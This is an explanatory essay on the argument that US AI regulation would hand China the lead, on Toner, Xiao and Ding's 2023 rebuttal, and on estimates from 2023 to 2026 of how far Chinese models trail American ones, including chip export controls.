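# The "China card" against AI regulation and Helen Toner's rebuttal

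## The claim that AI rules would help China, 2017 to mid-2023

The China argument is the claim that regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States would let China take the lead in the technology. American executives and politicians have used versions of it against privacy law, antitrust law and AI rules, and critics call this "playing the China card". Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in June 2023 in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They accepted that the worry made sense "in the abstract" but judged it overblown and no reason for Congress to delay legislation.

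Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and served from 2021 to 2023 on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Ding describes himself in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* as an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University who publishes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Xiao contributed remarks heard first-hand in the Chinese industry to the essay, including a chief executive's joke about censorship.

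### How the claim spread

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan. *Regulate or Compete*, a 2023 newsletter post from Navigating AI Risks, gives the plan's goal as becoming the "major AI innovation centre in the world" by 2030. American defence circles took notice at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the coming contest to the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the claim.

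The claim reached the Senate on April 10, 2018, when two committees questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had bought Facebook users' data from an app developer. Senator Bill Nelson said 87 million people were affected, according to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which kinds of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg replied, as VentureBeat printed it, that companies should obtain special consent for features like face recognition, but that Americans still had to be free to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was objecting to limits on face recognition while accepting a consent requirement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, later overstated his objection by presenting him as warning against consent requirements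 themselves.

A press photographer also photographed Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which included the prepared antitrust reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Toner, Xiao and Ding write that he gave Congress this warning, while AI Now cites only the notes. Zuckerberg's deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said publicly in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, extended the claim from privacy and antitrust to AI in general. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, and its final report of March 2021 warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". On the Hoover Institution's podcast *The Pacific Century*, he described China as "an able competitor" with different values that was executing well against its goals. He made an argument about rules in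 an interview the same year, quoted in Navigating AI Risks. He asked why regulators shouldn't wait "until something bad happens" and then work out how to regulate, since "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". He was objecting to any rule made before harm occurs, not to a particular bill.

A more specific proposal to oppose came in spring 2023, when an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. About 27,000 people had signed it by mid-May. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In April, Schmidt told an Australian newspaper that a pause "will simply benefit China", though he wanted everyone to meet quickly about guardrails (Fortune, 2023). By May he was saying that he would much rather have "an agreement among the key players", according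 to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised China before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, and the exchange reads differently in full than in quotation. Senator Peter Welch had argued for a new federal agency and asked what perils Congress should keep in mind when designing it. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman names two. One was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The other was loading small companies and open-source projects with burdens that only a firm like OpenAI could carry. Earlier that morning he had told Senator Lindsey Graham that OpenAI had been calling for licences and would be "enthusiastic" about an agency, and he agreed that it should have the power to take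 a licence away, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. Altman, then, supported the rule at stake, and China came in as something to guard against in its design. Toner, Xiao and Ding leave out Welch's question, though they do say that industry leaders were asking for regulation. (Two years later Altman was cooler, and told senators he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", in Tech Policy Press's account of that hearing.)

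Also in May 2023, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, called the American position "relatively precarious" and said the United States had to move fastest. Toner, Xiao and Ding quote him without saying where he made the remarks, and he does not mention any rule in the quotation. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

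Each of these men made part of the argument that AI rules would help China, but none of the quotations contains all of it. Zuckerberg and Altman said rules could slow Americans down, and Schmidt said China was not slowing itself down. Wang thought the American lead was thin, and Andreessen thought losing it would be the worst outcome.

### The four premises

Written out, the China argument has four premises:

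1. US rules would slow US developers enough to matter.
2. Nothing would hold Chinese developers back as much.
3. The US lead is small enough to lose this way.
4. Losing it would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

A little arithmetic shows how the first three fit together. If the US lead is *L* months, a rule delays American developers by *d* months, and Chinese developers lose *c* months over the same period to restrictions of their own, the lead afterwards is *L* − (*d* − *c*). With a lead of 24 months, a six-month delay, and no Chinese slowdown, the United States is still 18 months ahead. With a lead of five months, the same delay puts it a month behind. If Chinese developers also lose six months, the lead doesn't change, whatever its size.

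So the argument fails if any one premise is false. Without premise 1 there is no slowdown, and without premise 2 both countries slow together. Without premise 3 the United States moves more slowly but stays ahead. If only premise 4 is false, the United States loses its lead, but the rules are still worth having. An advocate can reasonably soften premise 3 by saying that a shrinking lead is bad even if it never reaches zero. But the argument then depends more on premise 4, because the advocate must explain why having an 18-month lead instead of a 24-month one is bad enough to outweigh the harms.

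The best argument for premise 1 is about how legislatures behave. Senator John Kennedy asked the May 2023 witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI and might rush to act anyway, harming the technology. Navigating AI Risks favours regulation but acknowledges that uniform rules for small and very large models could stifle useful work. Ten rules that are each tolerable may also be intolerable together. But the same post gives a counterexample from 1974, when Congress limited cardholders' liability for credit-card fraud. The payment networks, which now bore the losses, built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud, and public trust in cards grew.

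For premise 2, a Microsoft executive told the news site Vox that institutions in China would not slow down just because Americans had decided to. If this means that China has no rules, it is false. AI Now points to China's growing body of data-protection law and its antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. A comparative claim is stronger, and the writer Robert Wright, who opposes the argument, came close to making it in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* in spring 2023. He allowed that Beijing may restrict what the public can use while it intensifies work in government laboratories, though he thought central control would slow the work down anyway. If he is right about the laboratories, we can infer little from strict rules for Chinese chatbots about the Chinese systems that most worry American officials.

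Premise 3 is persuasive because outsiders in 2023 had only rough ways to measure the lead. A follower who can read the leader's papers also skips many of the leader's failed experiments, so a gap can close faster than it opened. Schmidt's later organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in 2022 that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the race. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the United States was years ahead.

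Premise 4 is partly about power and partly about whose values a technology carries. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Schmidt asked readers to imagine a world in which China had defined and built most of the platforms they use. Someone concerned mainly with safety could also accept a version of this premise. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it, for instance by holding back a finished model for more tests, without a rival overtaking it. American regulators also have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing. If a domestic rule moved the most capable models abroad, it might prevent some harms at home but leave the most dangerous systems under less supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a company founded by researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace, argued in 2024 that a group of allied countries should stay ahead of authoritarian ones.

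But Amodei proposed building quickly and tightening export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. I think his version of the case is most useful for showing that premises 3 and 4 are reasons to protect the lead, by whatever means, and count against domestic rules only if premises 1 and 2 also hold.

Wright also raised a problem for premise 4. If hasty deployment throws American society into chaos while China stays stable, the United States will have lost the contest by hurrying. The harms that rules prevent therefore count on both sides of the comparison.

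### Which rules it works against

Premise 1 holds better for some rules than for others. In May 2023, the senators and witnesses discussed at least four kinds of rules, which would impose very different burdens.

Disclosure rules would slow developers the least. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted companies to reveal what data they train a model on and how it performs. A developer mostly has this information already, and writing it up does not interrupt training. Navigating AI Risks expects audits and reporting duties to have "a minimal impact" on the pace of research. The post offers no measurement, but the expectation is plausible, so Premise 1 is weak here. A more serious worry is that published details would help Chinese rivals copy the models. That is a separate mechanism from slowing research, and it has a simple remedy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor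 at New York University, told the senators that an enforcement body could inspect the systems and the data without the general public seeing everything.

Testing before release is a greater burden. Marcus proposed a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before a system reaches 100 million people. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. A duty to test adds little for a company that already does this, unless the regulator is slower than the company. Marcus also distinguished research, which he agreed must keep pace with foreign rivals, from deployment at massive scale. The two are linked, however, because sales of one model help pay for the next, so long delays at the regulator would eventually slow research too.

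The cost of liability is hard to predict. Senator Josh Hawley suggested a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. IBM itself favoured liability tied to a standard of reasonable care, under which a careful developer's main expense would be its precautions. Open-ended damages could have the effect that people who make the China argument predict, and lead companies to drop harmless products for fear of lawsuits.

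A pause stops the work itself, so premise 1 holds almost by definition. Even supporters of regulation cited China against a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had opened it by saying that safeguards do not oppose innovation, rejected "a flat stop sign" because the country had "adversaries that are moving ahead". But Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so the letter's pause would have delayed that model very little. He was more concerned about whether the pause would be extended for another six months. The China argument is strongest against a long or open-ended pause by one country alone, and making it against such a pause does not show that it also applies to a disclosure law.

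### The speakers' interests

All five men had money or position at stake. Zuckerberg's company faced privacy rules and calls for its break-up. Wang's company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Andreessen invests in technology companies. Schmidt had led Google. After his commission closed in October 2021, he continued its work through the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer's account of reporting in *The New Yorker*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Altman reportedly said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match the Chinese project, but one official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

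Organised lobbying followed the same pattern. In September 2021 a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national-security dangers of House antitrust bills, and former security officials followed with a similar letter. *Politico* then found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies, as AI Now recounts.

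The critics have connections too. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the essay appeared. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET, Toner's employer. Transformer grants that some who warn of a race with China are true believers with legitimate concerns.

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word, as they often do with premise 1, because developers know their own costs and regulators mostly do not. It matters much less for premises 2 and 3, because anyone can read China's published regulations and compare the two countries' models. Most of Toner, Xiao and Ding's reply concerns those two premises.

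## The June 2023 essay and its evidence

When Toner (2023) announced the essay on June 2, she wrote of the China argument, "This is not a good argument!" In the essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding doubt that new rules would slow American developers, but add that even if the rules did, China "does not appear poised to surge ahead". Most of the essay defends this second claim with evidence about how far behind Chinese LLMs were and what was holding them back.

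### How far behind

The essay bases its estimate of how long Chinese models take to match American ones on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who said that Chinese LLMs were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. It does not give the number of researchers or the measure they had in mind.

Two of the three had also studied Chinese models more systematically. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. They recorded each model's developers, funding, data, benchmark scores and compute (the computing power used to train it). They also read Chinese online discussion about the models and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, some of whom had built them.

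The sample has limits. Ding and Xiao did not try to list every model, and they included image and video generators alongside language models. They aimed for the most significant projects, but one of the 26, ConSERT, needed only a few minutes of training on a single chip. The latest model in the sample came out on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT, so the study covers none of the Chinese models developed in response to it.

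Ding and Xiao's verdict was also milder than the essay's. They judged the top Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones, partly because of their size and partly because some did well on English-language tests. The lag depends heavily on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | American model | Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | GPT-3, May 2020 | PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months |
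| Training compute | GPT-3, May 2020 | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | 16 to 17 months |
| Benchmark performance, as Ding put it in June 2023 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Several models | 18 to 24 months |
| Judgement of Chinese researchers, in the essay | Best US models of 2023 | None yet | 24 to 36 months or more |

The first row is the least informative because a developer can add parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information, without making the model much better. The first three rows measure how long China took to match a model from 2020, while the researchers in the last row compared China with the newest American systems. Ding said this later lag might be longer because the main advance between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, in his view, was training on human feedback. He had seen no such training in the 26 Chinese models, though he said he might have missed it.

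The estimate of "two or three years" was plausible but not firmly supported. The essay's conclusion doesn't depend on a lead that long, because a six-month American delay would have cut even an 18-month lead only to a year.

The essay's best example of hype is WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, announced in the summer of 2021. *Forbes* was impressed by its 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. But WuDao 2.0 was a series of models, and the figure did not describe a single language model. Ding and Xiao list a language model and an image generator among its parts. The standard version of the language model had 11 billion parameters. A second version had 198 billion, but it was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters on each input. The Academy published no paper that clearly described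 the 1.75-trillion-parameter system, so outsiders had little to check.

The essay's other two examples are weaker. Baidu, China's main search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot using only prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it did poorly at basic mathematics and translation. That is fair evidence about one hurried product, but a first version can improve quickly.

The last example is a case of plagiarism. In August 2021, more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long paper on "foundation models", the category that includes LLMs. Seven months later the Beijing Academy released a 200-page review of a related subject, and a Google researcher found that large parts of it came from other people's papers. Chinese journalists suspected that senior staff had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section. Toner, Xiao and Ding take the episode as a sign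 of the strain of keeping up. Ding and Xiao had earlier concluded only that the Academy might struggle to coordinate so many authors and check their work. On either reading, we can learn something about the Academy's management from the episode, but very little about its models.

### Foreign research and American chips

Toner, Xiao and Ding compare Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Chinese teams mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, so if research slowed elsewhere, it would probably slow in China too. Ding found a similar reliance on foreign software. In a 2021 survey of computer-vision researchers and students in China, only about 3% said they would use Chinese programming frameworks, and most used American ones.

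If the comparison holds, an American slowdown would also slow China, so the United States would lose less of its lead. For example, if Chinese developers lost half a month for every month American developers lost, a six-month American delay would shorten the lead by only three months. The authors don't estimate the real proportion. Following also makes it easier to stay close, as it does for a cyclist in a slipstream. China's dependence on foreign research is therefore a good reason to doubt that it would overtake the United States, but gives little reason to expect the gap to stay wide.

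The essay's best-known finding is that 17 Chinese models were trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three on Chinese chips. These counts match the table in the 2023 study, which includes six more models whose developers did not name a chip maker. Nvidia's share of all 26 was therefore between 65% and 88%. One of the 17, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, also used Huawei chips. The essay describes the models as LLMs, although several of them generate images.

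The basic finding of dependence still holds, and military purchases also support it. In *AI Competition*, a mid-2023 edition of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Greg Allen of CSIS described a CSET review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product.

PanGu-α, one of the three models trained on Chinese chips, suggests that doing without Nvidia chips limited training. Huawei gave it 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but stopped training after 40 billion tokens (the word fragments an LLM learns from), using about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Alibaba also cut the training of its PLUG model, from a planned 120 days to 35, even though it had planned to use Nvidia chips. Chinese developers were short of computing power in general, as well as good Chinese chips.

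The chip count is less useful as a forecast. Of the 26 models, 22 came out before October 7, 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The count therefore mostly reflects what developers chose when they could buy freely, which may differ from what they could manage under restrictions. Allen thought some Chinese chip designers had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the controls cut them off from advanced manufacturing. If so, this part of the American lead depended on the United States maintaining the controls. The controls were also incomplete, since, as the essay acknowledges, Chinese groups could still legally rent top American chips through cloud providers.

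### Constraints inside China

The essay's case against premise 2, that nothing would hold Chinese developers back as much, starts with the economy. A slump and a wave of regulatory scrutiny had led many Chinese start-ups to base themselves abroad and sell to foreign customers. The authors say only that pessimism "may hamper" AI work and give no figures.

The essay also describes how censorship limits Chinese LLMs. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's LLMs aren't even allowed to count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, and "89" recalls the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Developers have no precise way to keep an LLM off a subject, so blocking forbidden answers also blocks useful ones. Companies everywhere face this trade-off, but the consequences of a mistake can be much worse for a Chinese company, so it restricts more. Ernie Bot gave canned replies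 about Xi Jinping. Some users of XiaoIce, a chatbot spun out of Microsoft, told the authors that it had become less capable over time.

Ding expected Chinese firms to need a second filter on finished answers, which he called "a huge burden", but he thought they could avoid it by building products for businesses rather than the public. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University made a similar prediction in DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023). Baidu was putting Ernie into cars and household goods, which people rarely ask about politics. Censorship was therefore a heavier burden on chatbots than on Chinese AI as a whole.

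The essay also relies on two sets of regulations. The first took effect on January 10, 2023, and covers "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Toner, Xiao and Ding write that it holds companies responsible when their tools contradict the Communist Party line, because it obliges them to "dispel rumors". In AGORA's translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the article they quote is narrower. It applies when a provider discovers someone using its service to spread false information, and requires the provider to counter the rumour, keep records and report to the authorities. The broader reading is still reasonable, because other articles require providers to follow the "correct political direction" and review both what users type and what the system produces.

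The second set was only a draft, which China's internet regulator published for comment on April 11, 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Both AI-generated content and training data would have to be "true and accurate". Companies train LLMs on enormous amounts of web text, and nobody can verify all of it. Providers would also be responsible for everything their models produced, even when another company had built the application. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have three months to retrain it not to do so again.

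Toner's comments on this draft in April were less certain than the June essay. She told DigiChina that the data rules would most likely leave Chinese groups struggling to assemble large enough datasets, but might also push them to build better filters and gain an advantage. The essay mentions only the burden. It also states that the draft would apply to research and development practices, although Toner had pointed out in April that only the opening statement of scope mentioned research and that the other articles dealt with providers of products and services. The final rules that summer did not cover laboratory research, according to *AISN 15*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter.

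Ding, who co-wrote the essay, thought Beijing would probably soften the data rules, the strictest ones the essay cited, as it had softened earlier drafts. He expected it to keep the demand for political control.

Bill Drexel, another contributor to *AI Competition*, answered this kind of argument without naming the essay. He wrote that AI safety advocates point to China's regulations when American lawmakers worry about falling behind, but that Chinese laws are "highly flexible on implementation" and serve the Party's interests at any given moment. He expected Beijing to use its rules to build competitive and obedient companies.

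Drexel's objection is a good one against using the April draft as evidence, because strict rules on paper are weak evidence of strict enforcement. The objection is weaker against the evidence on censorship, which includes how companies behaved. Flexible enforcement can also make a company more cautious, since officials can later punish a violation they had ignored.

### The Cold War comparison and the call for legislation

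Toner, Xiao and Ding also draw on the Cold War to warn against letting anxiety about China decide AI policy. Inflated estimates of Soviet strength convinced American officials that the United States faced a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed.

The Cold War comparison is a reason to check claims about a rival, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim is wrong. Americans have also underestimated the Soviet Union, whose first atomic test, in 1949, came years earlier than most American intelligence estimates had predicted. Exaggerations about AI should be easier to correct, which favours the authors, because outsiders could try many Chinese models for themselves, while Cold War analysts were counting hidden weapons.

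The essay then argues that the United States "most risks falling behind" in regulation itself. China already had binding rules, and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. The United States had detailed but voluntary guidance in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks. The essay calls on Congress to make the main principles of these documents enforceable. It leaves open where to house the new authority, what part outside auditors should play, what companies should disclose and who should pay when something goes wrong.

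The June 2023 essay did not propose a bill, so no one could estimate how much delay its rules would cause. Its reassurance is most convincing for lighter kinds of regulation, such as audits and disclosure. But it also called for guardrails around "the rapid advance of AI research", which could mean much more demanding rules.

### What the argument depends on

The essay directly attacks the second and third of the four premises. It expresses doubt about the first but gives little evidence against it. That spring, according to CSET, Toner told the news site Axios that an AI industry can't thrive if consumers don't trust its products enough to use them. The essay doesn't develop this argument against the first premise.

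The essay does not dispute the fourth premise either, that losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. It accepts that crippling American companies while Chinese ones flourished would be against American interests. It warns that harms from AI will multiply without regulation but never weighs those harms against the loss of the lead.

This choice made the essay persuasive to readers who cared most about competition, because they could accept its argument without changing their priorities. It also tied the conclusion to facts that could change. A law passed in 2023 would still apply years later, when the lag might be shorter, Chinese chips better and Beijing's rules looser. The authors concede that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but they don't say what American regulators should do if that happens.

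The argument also appears inconsistent, since regulation that slows Chinese companies should slow American ones too. The authors answer that careful regulation need not obstruct innovation, while China's approach was so heavy-handed that it might. This answer holds up logically, because developers can meet a duty to publish test results but cannot guarantee that every answer is true.

The answer assumes that Congress would write careful rules, which people who make the China argument doubt. An American law could repeat the burdensome features of the Chinese draft, for instance by making developers liable for every harmful output. Beijing could also rewrite its own rules more carefully and remove much of the handicap that the essay describes.

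Zach Stein-Perlman's September 2023 post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, made a more useful distinction. He applied the worry about China only to rules that slow American progress towards powerful systems, such as strong limits on large training runs, and not to incident reporting or clearer liability. The essay's own account of China's dependence implies that restrictions on publishing research or sharing trained models could even slow foreign developers more than American ones. Unlike the essay's reassurance, his distinction would hold even if the American lead were small.

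The *Regulate or Compete* post from Navigating AI Risks had reached much the same conclusion as the essay by a slightly different route. It addressed whether regulation is desirable given its effect on innovation, and whether the United States is on course to keep its lead. On the second question, it cited the views of researchers, investors and chief executives, and international rankings it described as imprecise. It added that only 1.4% of the internet is in Chinese, against 60.4% in English, which could leave Chinese developers short of training text. It also cited the 2021 crackdown on technology companies, which wiped out $1 trillion of their market value, as evidence that Beijing would sacrifice growth for control.

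The post goes further than the essay on premise 1, giving examples of rules that encouraged innovation, and on premise 4, including large-scale accidents and even human extinction among the risks. It concludes that the lead and the risks together justify guardrails "even if it stifles innovation". It also draws on Ding's idea that a country gains power from diffusion, the spread of a technology through its economy, as well as from invention. Ding had counted about 400 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China, which he took as a sign that China would struggle to put AI to wide use.

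But the post made a stronger claim about chips than the essay did. It said American export controls "all but guarantee" that China will lack the semiconductors for the next generation of AI systems. It conceded in a footnote that the controls might, in the long run, push China to build its own chip supply chain.

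## China's lag and China's rules after the essay, 2023 to 2026

The two- or three-year American lead the essay described no longer exists. Most estimates made during 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, and the estimates differ largely because they use different tests.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a Chinese model's lag as the time between it and the first American model that scored as high on the same tests. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses this method to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with publicly available closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days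 before Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had done better. The lag grows every day until a better open model is released, so it is shorter on launch day than in later measurements.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two gaps were similar. But in mid-2024 the best open-weight model was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta. The comparison also misses any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

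The choice of test makes a bigger difference. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

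CAISI borrowed its method from the design of school exams. It takes the probability that a model solves a task to be σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model one ability score. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task.

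V4 did worst on tests that its developers could not easily have prepared for. On one public mathematics test it scored 97%, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and a test on which every model scores above 90% does not distinguish well between them. CAISI, an American agency, committed to its list of tests in advance, which made it harder to pick tests that flatter American models. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up.

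Two reports published six days apart in July 2026 gave very different pictures of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in a ranking by Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found it well behind the best American models. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,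 so even a model that is well behind can be dangerous.

Most of these estimates leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI waited longer to release GPT-4 than several of the lags in dispute. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the estimates could be too long or too short. But any American company that tests for longer before release will make the public lag look shorter than the real one.

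### From years to months

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, changed American opinion about how far China lagged in AI, and politicians soon cited it in fights over regulation. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first such model, o1-preview, 130 days earlier. DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

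Toner revised her estimate of the lag to about nine months in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American government's figures for the following summer were lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and matched a model from February in cyberattack skills. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag for the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

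| Date | Chinese model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Best models of the time | Chinese researchers' judgement, in the essay | 24 to 36 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | General index, Raschka | 4 months |
| September 2025 | Best models of the time | Toner's judgement, 80,000 Hours | About 9 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and private tests, CAISI | About 8 months |
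| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests, CAISI | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General index, Raschka | 3 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack skills, Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, Raschka | 3 months |

Most of the fall in China's lag came before or around DeepSeek's R1, and the evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average on its general index, and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cyberattack skills was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed to between four and seven. CFR thinks the overall gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up the development of their next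 models.

A lag of a given number of months also means a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly than when they are improving slowly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

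The shorter lag removes the essay's margin for error. Suppose the American lead is four months and a rule delays American developers by six. If China keeps its own pace, it ends up two months ahead. If Chinese developers rely on American work enough to lose half a month for every month the Americans lose, the United States stays one month ahead. In 2023 the United States would have stayed ahead in both cases. A rule that delays American developers by two weeks still makes little difference, but whether the United States would keep its lead through a long pause now depends on how much China relies on American work.

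### American chips and American models

The essay's claim that Chinese developers depended on American chips has held up better than its estimate of China's lag. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to V3's technical report. Nvidia had designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips to comply with the American export limits of October 2022. R1 therefore supported the claim about dependence, but it also showed how much Chinese developers could achieve with second-best chips.

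Chinese companies could also use better Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad, much as the essay had pointed out. The United States restricted this on November 19, 2026. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

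That would make the lag much longer. If Moonshot releases a model three months behind the frontier and replaces it six months later, its lag peaks at nine months, compared with fifteen if the replacement takes a year. Another Chinese company could fill the gap, though the rule applies to its rented chips too. The forecast comes from people whose interests readers can't check, and the rule is too recent to have shown any effect on models.

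Toner puts more weight on the machines that make chips. She told 80,000 Hours that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so China can't buy them elsewhere. By withholding these machines, the United States slows the growth of China's chip industry and keeps China dependent on American chips. She thought Washington had enforced these limits poorly while it argued about sales of the chips themselves. Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips. Toner suspected this was partly a bargaining position, but it could also be a sign that Beijing wanted to end the dependence even if that set back its AI developers.

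The other form of dependence the essay described, on foreign research, has become more direct. Developers can now use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such work and so provide few examples to copy. It would also explain how a model could please ordinary users while failing at building attacks. But it remains a conjecture, and Moonshot may just have trained less on cybersecurity.

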